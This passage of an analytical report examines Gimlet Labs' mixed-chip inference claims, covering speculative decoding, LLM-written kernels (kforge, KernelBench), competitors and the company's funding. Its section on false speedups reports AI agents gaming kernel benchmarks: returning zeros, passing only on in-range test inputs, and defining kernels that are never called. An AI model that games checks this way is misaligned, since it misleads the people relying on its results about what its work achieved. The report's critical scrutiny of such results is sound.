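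Later accounts combined the two gains. In June, when Corsair went into full production, d-Matrix (2026) cited "independent testing by Gimlet Labs" in which adding Corsair cut response time from 24 seconds to less than two, "as opposed to using GPUs only". That drop is measured from ordinary decoding, so it includes the gain from speculative decoding, but a buyer would naturally credit all of it to the card. A buyer whose GPUs already use speculative decoding should expect a speedup closer to 2.6 times.

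The testing wasn't independent either. Of the post's seven authors, James Bartlett, Natalie Serrino and Asgar work at Gimlet, and Sudeep Bhoja co-founded d-Matrix. Gimlet was also preparing to sell access to the combined system. Converge Digest lists Bhoja as a founder in its article on the production launch, but repeats the claim that the testing was independent.

Asgar came close to the same mistake in the Cerebral Valley interview. He first compared Corsair with GPUs running the same speculative decoding, which is the right comparison, then said "a 20 second request becomes 2 seconds". He may only have been illustrating a tenfold gain, but in the published breakdown, GPUs with speculative decoding already finish in under 5 seconds.

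### Drafting a whole block on GPUs

Three months after the test, NVIDIA promoted a method that makes a fast drafting chip less useful. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had introduced it that February in *DFlash* (2026). An ordinary draft model guesses one token at a time, so a 15-token draft takes 15 passes. DFlash guesses a whole block of tokens in a single pass, using the target model's internal state. The target model still checks every guess, so the answer's quality doesn't suffer.

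In June, NVIDIA tested DFlash on eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs with gpt-oss-120b, the same target model as in Gimlet's test. It used coding tasks from *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for speculative decoding. With the same number of users, each user's tokens arrived 2.6 times as fast with DFlash as without drafting, and 1.8 times as fast with EAGLE-3. On writing tasks, tokens arrived 1.8 times as fast with DFlash as without drafting.

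NVIDIA's headline 15x figure is for total throughput when each user gets 500 to 600 tokens a second. Ordinary decoding can reach that speed only with very few simultaneous users, so its total throughput there is very low and almost any improvement becomes a large multiple. The choice of operating point can inflate a comparison between mixed chips and GPUs in the same way.

Gimlet's fastest set-up generated about 1,000 tokens in under 2 seconds, or a little over 500 tokens a second. NVIDIA reached the same speeds on GPUs alone, though the two results aren't directly comparable because NVIDIA used eight of its newest GPUs and didn't hold energy constant.

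DFlash also speeds up larger models. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) reports that a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight B200s ran more than 4.3 times as fast with DFlash for a single user on HumanEval.

This weakens the argument for Corsair, as the invented example shows. If the GPU drafts 15 tokens in one 2-millisecond pass, at the same acceptance rate of 92.6%, each round takes 12 milliseconds and yields 9.6 tokens, or nearly 800 a second. That is slightly faster than the SRAM-centric chip's best speed when drafting one token at a time. If the SRAM-centric chip used the new method too, its round would take 10.2 milliseconds, and its advantage over the GPU would shrink to 18%.

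*DScale* (2026) profiled DFlash on an A100 with an 8-billion-parameter target model and 16 simultaneous requests. Checking took 83.3% of the GPU's computing time and drafting took 10.9%, so a chip that drafted instantly would speed up this computation by only 12%. The shares will vary with the model and the number of users, but the target model's checking now takes most of the time, and Gimlet's setup left that work on GPUs.

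SRAM-centric chips could still help with the target model. d-Matrix seems to be moving in that direction while also improving its draft-model approach. Its *Newsroom* lists an October post on splitting attention and feed-forward layers between Corsair and H100s, and a November post on speculative decoding with the draft model on Corsair.

### Models above a trillion parameters

Gimlet has not published a benchmark for its claimed speedups on models with more than a trillion parameters. The test used a model about a tenth that size, with only about 5 billion parameters active per token. This makes the draft model unusually large relative to the work it is meant to save. Leviathan and colleagues got the best results with draft models about a hundredth the size of the target, and in their experiments drafting a token always took less than 5% as long as a pass through the target model. With a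 much larger target, each check takes longer, so drafting makes up a smaller share of the total time and a faster drafting chip can save less of it.

A bigger model could also benefit from the other ways of splitting, so the test doesn't settle the question. Asgar and colleagues repeated the claim in September without naming a model or giving measurements.

According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras' service at 981 output tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. The result is good evidence that SRAM-centric chips can run very large models quickly, but the test didn't involve Gimlet's software, and the comparison didn't hold power or cost equal.

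In October, Gimlet and Cerebras set a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second for their combined system but didn't name the model, Lagonsin reported. For a model the size of Kimi K2.6, that would be three times the speed Artificial Analysis measured. A much smaller model could reach the goal far more easily.

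## How does one program run well on chips from different makers?

A developer can write a model once, but every type of chip needs its own kernels, and the model's speed depends largely on their quality. Gimlet is developing a tool, kforge, that uses language models to write these kernels. It can produce correct kernels for GPUs from several makers, but the large speedups Gimlet reported in 2025 shrank on a better benchmark.

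### Why fast code is tied to one chip

Most developers write models in PyTorch, a framework in which one line can stand for a matrix multiplication. The line doesn't specify how to do the multiplication, so PyTorch picks a kernel for the chip in use, often one that the chipmaker's engineers have tuned for years. Engineers write these kernels in languages such as CUDA for NVIDIA's chips, HIP for AMD's and Metal for Apple's.

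Differences in hardware are harder to handle than translation between the languages. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that the hardware is the real obstacle, and that code written for an H100 can't be expected to work on AMD's MI355 or run fast on NVIDIA's own B200. For example, a fast matrix kernel copies blocks of each matrix into a small memory beside each of the chip's cores. That memory holds 228 KB on an H100 and 160 KB on an MI355X, so blocks sized to fill it on the H100 won't fit on the MI355X. Threads run in groups of 32 on NVIDIA's GPUs and 64 on AMD's data-centre GPUs, so a kernel that adds up results within a group also needs changes. The B200 lacks the matrix multiplication instructions that the fastest H100 kernels use.

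Tuning software for one maker's chips can make it faster, but it also makes switching to other chips harder. In *BaseRT*, the developers of an inference engine written only for Apple's chips report that it decodes up to 1.56 times as fast as llama.cpp, which supports many kinds of hardware. Meta uses NVIDIA, AMD and its own chips to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's long history of NVIDIA-specific work as an obstacle.

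### Can customers bring a PyTorch model unchanged?

Gimlet Labs has promised since its launch that developers won't need to rewrite their workloads. This is believable for a model made of standard operations, because PyTorch already has kernels for the main GPUs.

A program that uses unusual operations is less certain to run well on different makers' chips. When Gimlet tried 250 PyTorch programs on an Apple chip, 31 of them used operations that PyTorch didn't support on that chip. A model with custom CUDA kernels also needs new kernels for any chip not made by Nvidia, and a frontier lab's models are likely to contain many custom kernels.

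In such cases, Gimlet has code to rewrite even if the customer doesn't. Its automatic kernel writing doesn't run live, and Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet generates all its kernels "manually so we can verify they're actually correct". He didn't say whether engineers write the kernels themselves or run kforge and check its output. Either way, how soon a new model runs well on a new chip depends partly on how much time a small team has.

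### How kforge writes a kernel

The first research paper on the tool, by Sereda, St. John and colleagues (2025), in *KForge*, describes a loop modelled on the way a human kernel engineer works:

1. A language model receives a PyTorch program, along with a short example of a kernel for the target chip, and writes a replacement.
2. The system compiles and runs the replacement, then compares its output with the original program's.
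3. If any of this fails, the error goes into the next prompt and the model tries again.
4. Once the output is correct, a profiler measures how the kernel uses the chip. A second model reads the measurements and recommends one change.
5. The first model revises the kernel, and the system tests it again.

The experiments allowed five attempts. The second model is there because profilers produce far more data than is useful, and language models are worse at finding relevant details in long inputs. Apple provides no simple way for a program to get this data, so the researchers wrote a script that clicks through Apple's developer software and takes screenshots.

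The model can also start from an existing CUDA kernel. On the simplest problems, this raised the share of Metal kernels that Claude Opus 4 got right on its first attempt from 66% to 86%. But it lowered OpenAI's o3's share from 72% to 44% on medium problems, so the evidence that knowledge carries over from one chip to another is mixed.

### The Metal and H100 experiments

Gimlet tested its approach on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues designed the set to measure how well language models write fast kernels. Level 1 has single operations, Level 2 has short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has complete models or large parts of them.

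Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels*, published in August 2025, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on writing kernels for Apple's M4 Max. The baseline was PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one by one. Gimlet took the fastest correct kernel for each problem and counted the speedup as 1 if none beat the baseline, since a user could keep the original code.

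GPT-5 alone achieved an average speedup of about 1.2. Choosing the best kernel from all eight models raised it to 1.31, and adding CUDA examples and profiling raised it to 1.87. A few very large speedups pulled up that last average, and the median was 1.35. On a revised version of the benchmark, v0.1, the average fell to 1.24 according to the post's summary, or 1.22 according to its text.

Picking the fastest of many kernels can also produce a false speedup. If ten kernels are exactly as fast as the baseline, but each timing is typically off by 5%, the fastest of the ten will appear about 8% faster than it is. Timing that kernel again removes this bias.

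The October experiment, Gimlet Labs' *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100*, used a stronger baseline, comparing each kernel with the faster of eager mode and torch.compile, PyTorch's own optimizer. The average speedup was about 1.8x, with 2.3x at Level 1 and 1.4x at Level 3. On the 124 problems where torch.compile beat eager mode, it was 1.6x. But Gimlet used torch.compile's default settings, and a user who cares about speed might try its slower, more thorough search.

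### Why the gain shrank from 87% to 24%

Many problems in the original benchmark, v0, were too small. *KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, reports that dozens of them took only microseconds on an H100. At that scale, much of the measured time is the overhead of launching kernels.

The most common optimization is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a program has five operations, each with 1 microsecond of work and 10 microseconds of launch overhead, for a total of 55 microseconds. A fused kernel launches once and takes 15 microseconds, which is 3.7 times as fast. If each operation has 1,000 microseconds of work, fusion reduces the total from 5,050 to 5,010 microseconds, a gain of less than 1%. In practice, fusion also reduces memory reads and writes, so it still speeds up large inputs somewhat.

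The Stanford group therefore enlarged the problems at Levels 1 and 2 so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One of the simplest, which replaces negative numbers with zero, now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. The group also fixed problems in which the operations cancelled each other out.

Gimlet's H100 result comes from the old version, so it probably exaggerates the gain too. The largest speedups were at Level 1, where PyTorch's kernels are already well tuned and launch overhead matters most.

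The 2025 paper also shows that input size can change which version is faster. With eight images at a time, GPT-5's version of the image model MobileNetV2 took 1.8 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 2.78 for torch.compile. With 64 images, GPT-5's version took 19.9 milliseconds and torch.compile took 7.37. With batches that large, a data centre that combines many users' requests would be better off with torch.compile.

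### False speedups and how to catch them

Some speedups come from skipping computation. In one KernelBench problem, the program replaces every positive number, then every negative number, with zero, so the answer is always zero. The o3 model's version returned zeros directly and ran over 9,000 times as fast. That simplification is legitimate, but it is weak evidence of skill at writing kernels, and Gimlet excluded it.

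*AI Kernel Generation* (Serrino, 2025) describes another case, a 71,000-fold speedup that came from plainly wrong code. The original program limits numbers to between −1 and 1. All the test inputs were already in that range, so the agent's version returned them unchanged, and it would have given a wrong answer for any input outside the range.

The Stanford group lists other tricks, such as writing a kernel but never calling it. One of Gimlet's showcase examples has this problem. In its Metal post, Gimlet credits GPT-5 with making a Mamba 2 model 4.65 times as fast, mainly through fusion. But the printed code turns off its Metal kernels and runs ordinary PyTorch operations. The speedup may still be real, since the code also rearranges the calculation, but it can't have come from fused Metal kernels.

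Loose checks let other errors through. Gimlet accepted an output if it differed from the original by no more than 0.01 plus 1% of the original value. If every correct value is below 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. METR, which evaluates AI models, removed 45 of the benchmark's tasks for quality reasons when it built its own test (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025).

A kernel can also gain speed by calculating less precisely. One of the printed H100 kernels switches on TF32, a format that keeps 10 binary digits after the point instead of 23. PyTorch normally leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication, but any user can turn it on with one line of code.

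The remedies are fairly simple, though none catches everything. Larger and more varied inputs would have exposed the 71,000-fold speedup. The Stanford group also recommends comparing each result with the chip's physical limits. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at 16 bits, so a measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

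Gimlet has since added rules that let users reject kernels that lower precision. According to AI Engineer's *AI Kernel Generation* (2025), the company also has an early prototype that compares programs symbolically and has found errors that numerical tests missed. The prototype can't guarantee in general that a kernel is correct, so people still have to check the results.

### How well models write kernels in 2026

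AI models have quickly become better at writing correct kernels. The 2025 KForge paper reports that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, got about 60% of KernelBench right in the original study, while GPT-5 exceeded 90% at every level with five attempts. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* describes an agent system that solved all 250 problems. Making kernels fast is harder. In PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a related system beat torch.compile on 65 of the 100 Level 1 problems, with an average speedup of 1.56 on an H100.

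Gimlet's most informative test is in a second paper, *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote three small kernels for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a B200, and the researchers measured the speed of the whole model. Throughput was 2.12% higher than with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's heavily tuned inference software, averaged over seven runs. One of the kernels was up to 43% faster in isolation, but the three take up only a small part of the running time. The researchers did not rewrite the model's slowest kernels, for attention and matrix multiplication, because they came without source code.

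A 2% gain is worth having in a large data centre, and beating NVIDIA's engineers at all is impressive. But the researchers turned off TensorRT-LLM's automatic kernel selection to get repeatable timings, so the gain could differ in normal use.

The same paper reports a 5.13-fold speedup on 37 Level 2 problems on Intel's Arc B580, a consumer graphics card. Few hand-tuned kernels exist for this card, so the models had more room to improve performance. The models also used 16-bit matrix multiplications instead of KernelBench's usual 32-bit ones, and the paper doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the lower precision.

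Other developers report larger gains over hand-written code. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency Through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, from September 2026, found that agent-written kernels for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM. General-purpose kernels must handle many models and batch sizes, while an agent can write one for a single case. Zhang (2026), in *AccelOpt+Fixer for Triton on H100*, used an open-weight model and reports speedups of up to 6.78x over strong existing kernels. These figures are for individual kernels, so whole models would gain less.

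Most of this work is on NVIDIA chips, which have the most example code for models to learn from. Kforge supports GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple, but neither paper includes speed results for AMD. The papers also don't mention support for Gaudi 3, Corsair or Cerebras' processors, the chips behind Gimlet's largest claims about cost and speed.

### When two chips round differently

Even two correct kernels can give slightly different answers, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps matters. Chips that divide a sum into different blocks add the numbers in different orders. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, numbers just above 2,048 can be stored only in steps of two, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050.

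The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the system always picks the likeliest token and rounding reverses the choice once in 1,000 tokens. About 39% of 500-token answers would then change, and everything after the first changed token could differ too. The changed answers would not necessarily be worse. The same can happen on one GPU when the batch size changes, so mixed chips add to an existing problem.

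How much it matters depends on where the operator splits the model:

- With drafting on one chip and checking on another, rounding in the draft model affects only how many guesses the target accepts. The target's chip still determines the answer.
- With prefill and decode on different chips, the second chip works from a KV cache that the first one rounded in its own way.
- With attention and feed-forward layers on different chips, both chips' rounding affects every layer.

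Differences in number formats can cause larger errors than rounding. The H100 and AMD's MI300X use different versions of an 8-bit format, and the same bits generally represent half the value on the AMD chip. If the software passed a cache from one to the other without converting it, the values would be badly wrong. Converting it can also lose some precision or push large values out of range.

An operator therefore has to test a split model by checking whether it still does equally well on real tasks, rather than whether it produces exactly the same text as before. The tests have to include long tasks, where an early difference can change what an agent does later. If the scheduler moves work to whichever chips are free, as Gimlet says its software can, the operator has to test each combination of chips. A fault in an untested combination could appear only when the usual chips are busy, which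 would make it very hard to reproduce.

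## Who else can run models on mixed chips, and are mixed chips needed?

By December 2026, Cerebras was dividing requests between its own processors and AMD's GPUs, and NVIDIA and Amazon had paired their main chips with SRAM-centric ones. This supports Gimlet's view that one kind of chip isn't enough for inference, but it also gives customers several other places to buy mixed chips.

### "First and only"

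In its March press release, Gimlet Labs called its service the "industry's only multi-silicon inference cloud". SiliconANGLE wrote that it was "said to be the world's first and only" one. By September, Gimlet was calling the service "first" but not "only".

Whether the claim was ever true depends on what "multi-silicon" means. If it only means offering several kinds of chip, Amazon's cloud qualified years before Gimlet existed, because customers could already rent both NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's own inference chips. Under a stricter definition, the service must divide a single request between accelerators from different makers. The March claim was plausible by that definition, because the service Amazon and Cerebras had announced ten days earlier wasn't running yet. But Gimlet hadn't named a customer whose requests it divided this way.

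Gimlet was no longer the "only" inference cloud of mixed chips by 17 November at the latest, when Talpade (2026) announced in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that Cerebras' cloud was using AMD GPUs for prefill and CS-3 systems for decode in production. Whether Gimlet was "first" is harder to check without knowing when it began serving customers this way.

The main systems differ in what they divide and whose chips they use.

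| System | What it divides | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimlet | Prefill from decode, drafting from checking, or attention from feed-forward layers | Several makers' | Private deployments with Cerebras by October 2026 |
| Cerebras' cloud | Prefill from decode | AMD GPUs and Cerebras CS-3s | In production, November 2026 |
| NVIDIA with Cerebras | Prefill from decode | NVIDIA GB300s and Cerebras CS-3s | First deployments, December 2026 |
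| Amazon with Cerebras | Prefill from decode | Amazon Trainium and Cerebras CS-3s | Expected in early 2027 |
| Amazon alone | Prefill from decode | Trainium3 and Trainium3SR, both Amazon's | Limited preview, December 2026 |
| NVIDIA alone | The same three splits as Gimlet | Rubin GPUs and Groq-based LPX racks, both NVIDIA's | LPX in full production, August 2026 |
| SambaNova | Prefill from decode | NVIDIA H200s and SambaNova's accelerators | Speed results, July 2026 |

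On 14 November, Cerebras turned on the split for the gpt-oss-120b service that its cloud customers share. Throughput per megawatt on live traffic rose fivefold without slowing down individual users. The baseline was CS-3s doing both phases, so a GPU owner can't use the result to estimate the benefit of adding Cerebras machines. But it does show how poorly prefill suits CS-3s. If they were fully busy before and after the change, generating tokens had been using at most a fifth of their capacity.

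### Software for building a mixed system

An operator with suitable hardware can build much of such a system from free software. NVIDIA's Dynamo, an open-source framework, routes requests to prefill and decode machines, prioritizing those that already hold the relevant KV cache. It also moves caches between faster and slower memory. Red Hat launched llm-d in 2025 with Google, IBM, NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. llm-d does a similar job on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing software across many servers, and uses vLLM to run the models.

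Llm-d supports chips from several makers, but splitting one model between different makers' chips is harder because the chips must read the same cache. Neither project is a cloud, so they don't contradict Gimlet's claim. They do much of what the request router and cache manager do in Gimlet's 2025 design, but operators must still choose the chips and find fast kernels for them.

Cerebras also supplies the connection to its own machines. According to Talpade, its partners can take a complete software package or only the decode part, which they can join to their own prefill system. Gimlet, Amazon, Fireworks AI and General Compute all had early access to this, so the other three can also offer Gimlet's combination of GPUs and Cerebras systems.

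The research firm Sacra lists Fireworks, Baseten, Together AI, Modal and RunPod among Gimlet Labs' closest rivals. Baseten lets each step of an agent run on its own hardware, but it mostly uses GPUs. This is useful when an agent calls several models of different sizes, but it doesn't split a single model across different kinds of chip.

### Amazon pairs its own chips

In March, Amazon promised to launch its service with Cerebras "in the next couple of months", exclusively through Bedrock, its AI model platform. By August, Cerebras did not expect to be on Bedrock until the first quarter of 2027, according to *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026), a report on its earnings call. Cerebras has described demand for its machines as insatiable, so a shortage of them could explain the delay as easily as trouble connecting them to Amazon's Trainium chips.

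Amazon then announced an SRAM chip of its own. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the new system uses Trainium3 for prefill and the SRAM chip for decode. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two together. Since 2,200 is a peak, the usual speedup is probably less than 5.5 times.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Amazon has therefore given a speed for a named model in the size range where Gimlet claims large gains but has published no benchmark.

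Xie and colleagues also report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to other companies in 2027. Gimlet could add the chip to its cloud, but Amazon would also become more of a competitor. Microsoft is buying directly from Cerebras. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports that revenue from the agreement could begin in the first quarter.

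### NVIDIA and Groq

In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its leading engineers. Press reports valued the deal at $20 billion. The blogger jianyuh (2026), in *Nvidia Inference*, calls the deal a functional acquisition that avoided a long antitrust review.

NVIDIA used the technology in Groq 3 LPX, a rack designed to work beside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. According to NVIDIA, each LPX rack has 256 chips, with a total of 128 GB of SRAM and 40 petabytes a second of bandwidth. NVIDIA says the two racks can share work in three ways, the same three that Gimlet describes.

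Putting the feed-forward layers on LPX suits mixture-of-experts models because those layers hold nearly all of the models' parameters. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts the share at 97.7% for DeepSeek R1, or 669 billion of 685 billion. At half a byte each, these take up about 335 GB, which would fit in three LPX racks. The KV caches can stay in the GPUs' HBM, and a Rubin rack has more than 20 TB of it.

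Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on LPX with Google's Gemma 4 31B and 100,000 tokens of context. That is extremely fast for such a long text, but the model would easily fit in one LPX rack. For trillion-parameter models, NVIDIA claims, according to 3DTested, that Rubin and LPX together deliver 35 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell GPUs alone. Some of that gain must come from replacing Blackwell with the newer Rubin. The claim also assumes a price of $45 per million tokens, which is for very fast service. Comparing total output at such high speeds inflates the multiple, as with NVIDIA's 15x figure for DFlash.

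The Groq deal may confirm Gimlet's basic argument. NVIDIA had a strong incentive to keep selling GPUs for the whole job, yet it paid a reported $20 billion for a different kind of chip. ServeTheHome (2026) describes GPUs as great at prefill but "so-so at decode", and Groq's chips as filling a weak spot in NVIDIA's range. NVIDIA had also been planning a specialized prefill chip, Rubin CPX, but ServeTheHome reported that it had largely abandoned the idea to focus on LPX. Jon Peddie Research thinks mixed accelerators may become standard, though the cost of deploying LPX and how much of its capacity operators will use are still unknown.

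The other reading is worse for Gimlet, because NVIDIA's customers can now mix chips without leaving NVIDIA, which supplies both racks and the Dynamo software that coordinates them. An operator who buys this set gets a tested combination and has one company to call when it breaks. But the set doesn't let the operator use AMD's chips or put pressure on NVIDIA's prices.

Both readings seem right, and NVIDIA has since gone beyond its own chips. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) and Cerebras announced a joint design that uses GB300 GPUs for prefill and CS-3s for decode, with Dynamo coordinating the two. They plan to use NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and Cerebras' next two systems in 2027. The companies promised more throughput per megawatt but released no benchmark figures, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). This puts NVIDIA in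 direct competition with Gimlet, which had been pairing GPUs with Cerebras systems for customers since at least October.

### Can SRAM chips hold large models?

Ma and Patterson judge that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient". They argue that filling chips with SRAM was plausible when Cerebras and Groq were founded about a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew it. Both companies later had to add external DRAM.

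At one byte per parameter, Ergo's weights take up 1.1 TB. They would fill the SRAM of 25 CS-3s, leaving no room for users' text, while a single Rubin rack could hold them almost 19 times over. SRAM-centric systems can still run trillion-parameter models, as Cerebras' speed on Kimi K2.6 shows, so the main obstacle is the cost of having enough machines.

The judgement applies less to SRAM chips used beside GPUs, especially when the operator runs attention on the GPUs and the feed-forward layers on the SRAM chips. The SRAM then has to hold only the feed-forward weights, while the KV caches stay in the GPUs' HBM. The median coding-agent step described earlier has a 39 GB cache with Llama 3 70B. If they stored nothing else, an LPX rack's SRAM could hold only three such caches, while a Rubin rack's HBM could hold about 500.

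Ma and Patterson's point is stronger when the split is between prefill and decode, because the decode chips still have to hold all the weights and the caches of every user they are serving. The GPUs can take over prefill and store the caches of agents waiting for tools, but they can't do much else to save space on the decode chips.

### Arguments against mixed fleets

Mixed fleets are harder to maintain. Suppose an average of four servers at a site are broken and failures are independent. Nine spares are enough 99% of the time if all the servers are identical. If there are four types, with an average of one broken server of each, the operator needs four spares of each type for the same cover, or 16 in total. Mixed fleets also make the building more complicated. Raghuram and colleagues, who invested in Gimlet, concede that different systems need different networks, power and cooling, and that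 NVIDIA's and Cerebras' machines need water at different temperatures.

Gimlet can handle these problems for customers who use its cloud and spread the cost among them. But frontier labs that host the software themselves, or their data-centre suppliers, would still have to keep the spares and arrange the cooling.

Specialized chips can also sit idle when demand changes. In its March announcement with Amazon, Cerebras (2026) wrote that splitting prefill from decode is ideal for "large, stable workloads", but that most customers run a mix of work for which keeping the two together is still better. This is strong evidence because Cerebras sells the split. Cerebras expected most customers to want both arrangements and to send each workload to whichever suited it.

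Gimlet answers that its software moves work to other chips. NVIDIA similarly says that operators can move GPUs between prefill for the Cerebras system and unrelated jobs. But this flexibility comes mostly from the GPUs. An SRAM-centric chip has few other uses when there is too little decode work, and Cerebras' own results show that such a chip is inefficient at prefill.

Sharing the chips among many customers would help. If each customer's demand typically differs from its average by 40%, the total demand of 16 equally large customers typically differs from its average by only 10%, provided their demands vary independently. Gimlet would benefit less than this because many customers are busy during the same working hours and because it wants a small number of very large customers.

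Network delay is another concern. Ma and Patterson explain that decode sends frequent, small messages between chips, so the delay of each message matters more than the network's bandwidth. The problem is most serious when attention and feed-forward layers run on different chips, because data then has to move between chips at every layer.

Splitting prefill from decode avoids those transfers. But GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out that the network is still on the critical path, so any delay there holds up the answer. This matters most for agents. At 2,000 tokens a second, the median coding-agent step writes its 214 tokens in about a tenth of a second. If the decode machine has discarded the agent's 39 GB cache while waiting for a tool, reloading it over one 400-gigabit link takes about seven times as long as the writing. Eight links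 would cut the reload to a tenth of a second, which would still double the step's time.

Newer models ease the problem. In Ergo, three of every four attention layers use only recent text, so their caches stop growing once the text reaches a certain length. The same design would shrink the 39 GB cache to about 10 GB.

GPUs also keep getting better. Memory bandwidth rose almost sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, and drafting methods such as DFlash speed up inference on existing GPUs. If an operator buys specialized chips today, the next GPU could turn out to do the job well enough. But SRAM-centric chips are improving too, and Xie and colleagues found that Trainium3 gave better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300. Software that works with many chips lets an operator buy whichever is best at the time, though each new generation requires more kernels.

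The hardest objection for Gimlet to answer is that the largest companies can do all this themselves. Amazon designed its two chips and the system that joins them. A lab that has settled on one pair of chips could use Dynamo or Cerebras' software and have its own engineers do the rest. Gimlet has a better case with customers who use many kinds of chip, since six kinds can form 15 pairs, each of which needs its own testing and sometimes its own cache conversion.

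### Who needs a neutral supplier?

The customers with the most to gain are probably successful AI companies with heavy, steady traffic from agents and few infrastructure engineers. They can charge for speed, have enough work to keep specialized chips busy, and would struggle to build the software themselves. Newer cloud companies that own several generations of GPU could also benefit, particularly if they can't get more power and need to produce more tokens from what they have.

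A neutral supplier can also be useful to a large buyer that rarely mixes chips within a request. If the buyer's models already run well on AMD's and Amazon's chips, it can credibly threaten to buy fewer chips from NVIDIA. It would then depend on Gimlet's compiler and kernels instead, so it would want the right to keep using them if the relationship ended.

Hyperscalers that design their own chips have less to gain, as do companies with all-NVIDIA fleets that can add LPX. Small companies rarely have enough traffic to justify several kinds of hardware, and companies that run offline jobs have no reason to pay extra for speed.

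Frontier labs have the most traffic and the most to gain from faster agents, but they also have the engineers to build their own systems, so it is harder to predict whether they would use Gimlet's. Some already rent different chips from different clouds, but those chips are often in separate data centres, too far apart to share the work on each token. Such a lab might find Gimlet's software more useful for moving whole models between chips than for splitting each model across them.

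## How did Gimlet reach a $3 billion valuation less than six months later?

On 4 September 2026, Gimlet Labs announced a $300 million Series B at a valuation of $3 billion, bringing its total funding to $392 million. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sapphire Ventures was the other major investor. According to Z Potentials, Asgar told Bloomberg that the deal came together quickly because several investors had sent Gimlet unsolicited term sheets (written offers of a price and conditions).

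The $3 billion valuation was 30 to 300 times the eight-figure revenue Gimlet had claimed at its launch, so investors were paying mainly for expected growth. Much of that growth depends on data centres that Gimlet still has to fill with chips.

### Why investors wanted in

Raghuram and colleagues, writing for the lead investor, argue that the industry is running short of power, chips and memory, so a company that gets more tokens from the same power is in effect creating new capacity.

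Asgar and colleagues write that monthly token output rose sixfold in 12 months and that some projections have it rising another 20-fold by 2030, while the power used by AI data centres is expected to triple from about 18 gigawatts in 2025. Producing 20 times the tokens with three times the power would require almost seven times as many tokens per watt. Newer chips will provide some of that improvement with or without Gimlet.

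The investors' posts are weak evidence that Gimlet can provide the rest. Raghuram and colleagues repeat Gimlet's claim of gains of up to tenfold, but their firm says in its standard disclaimer that it has not independently verified information from companies it invests in. Sapphire Ventures writes that GPU fleets often run at 10% to 50% utilization, the same range that Asgar gave Cerebral Valley. Raghuram knows Gimlet well but isn't a neutral judge of it, since he sits on its board and invested in its seed round.

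### What three tranches do to a valuation

The Information reported that the round came in three tranches, or portions. Gimlet gave only the total and a single valuation in its announcements.

Startups use tranches in two ways. Investors may promise the full amount but pay some of it later, often when the company reaches agreed targets, so the company starts with less cash than the announcement suggests. Or investors may buy shares in the same round at different prices, and the company announces the highest. The Information presented the deal as a sign of an "AI funding frenzy", which fits rising prices better than delayed payments, though a deal can combine the two.

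Under the second arrangement, the announced valuation can be much higher than the average valuation at which investors bought in. As a hypothetical example, suppose investors put in $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, another $100 million at $2 billion and a final $100 million at $3 billion, each valuation including the new money. The first group gets 10% of the company, the second 5% and the third 3.3%. After the later sales dilute the earlier shares, the three groups together own 17.35%. Their average price values the company at about $1.7 billion, although the announced valuation is $3 billion. If everyone had paid the top price, $300 million would have bought only 10%.

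Early buyers like this arrangement because it gives them an immediate paper profit. In the example, the first group's $100 million stake is worth about $275 million at the final price. The company gets a valuation that impresses customers and recruits, but its next investors may not value it above $3 billion unless it has grown enough to justify that price.

### Sixteen times what?

The Information reported a 16-fold rise from PitchBook's earlier valuation of about $188 million. The actual increase depends on what the $188 million measures. The table is based on the assumptions that the $3 billion includes the new $300 million and that all Series B investors paid the same price.

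| If $188 million was Gimlet's value | Value after the Series A | Share sold for $80 million | Rise in the value of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Series A | $188 million | 43% | 14-fold |
| Just before the Series A | $268 million | 30% | 10-fold |

Even in the first row, the rise is less than 16-fold, because $300 million of the new valuation is cash the investors just put in.

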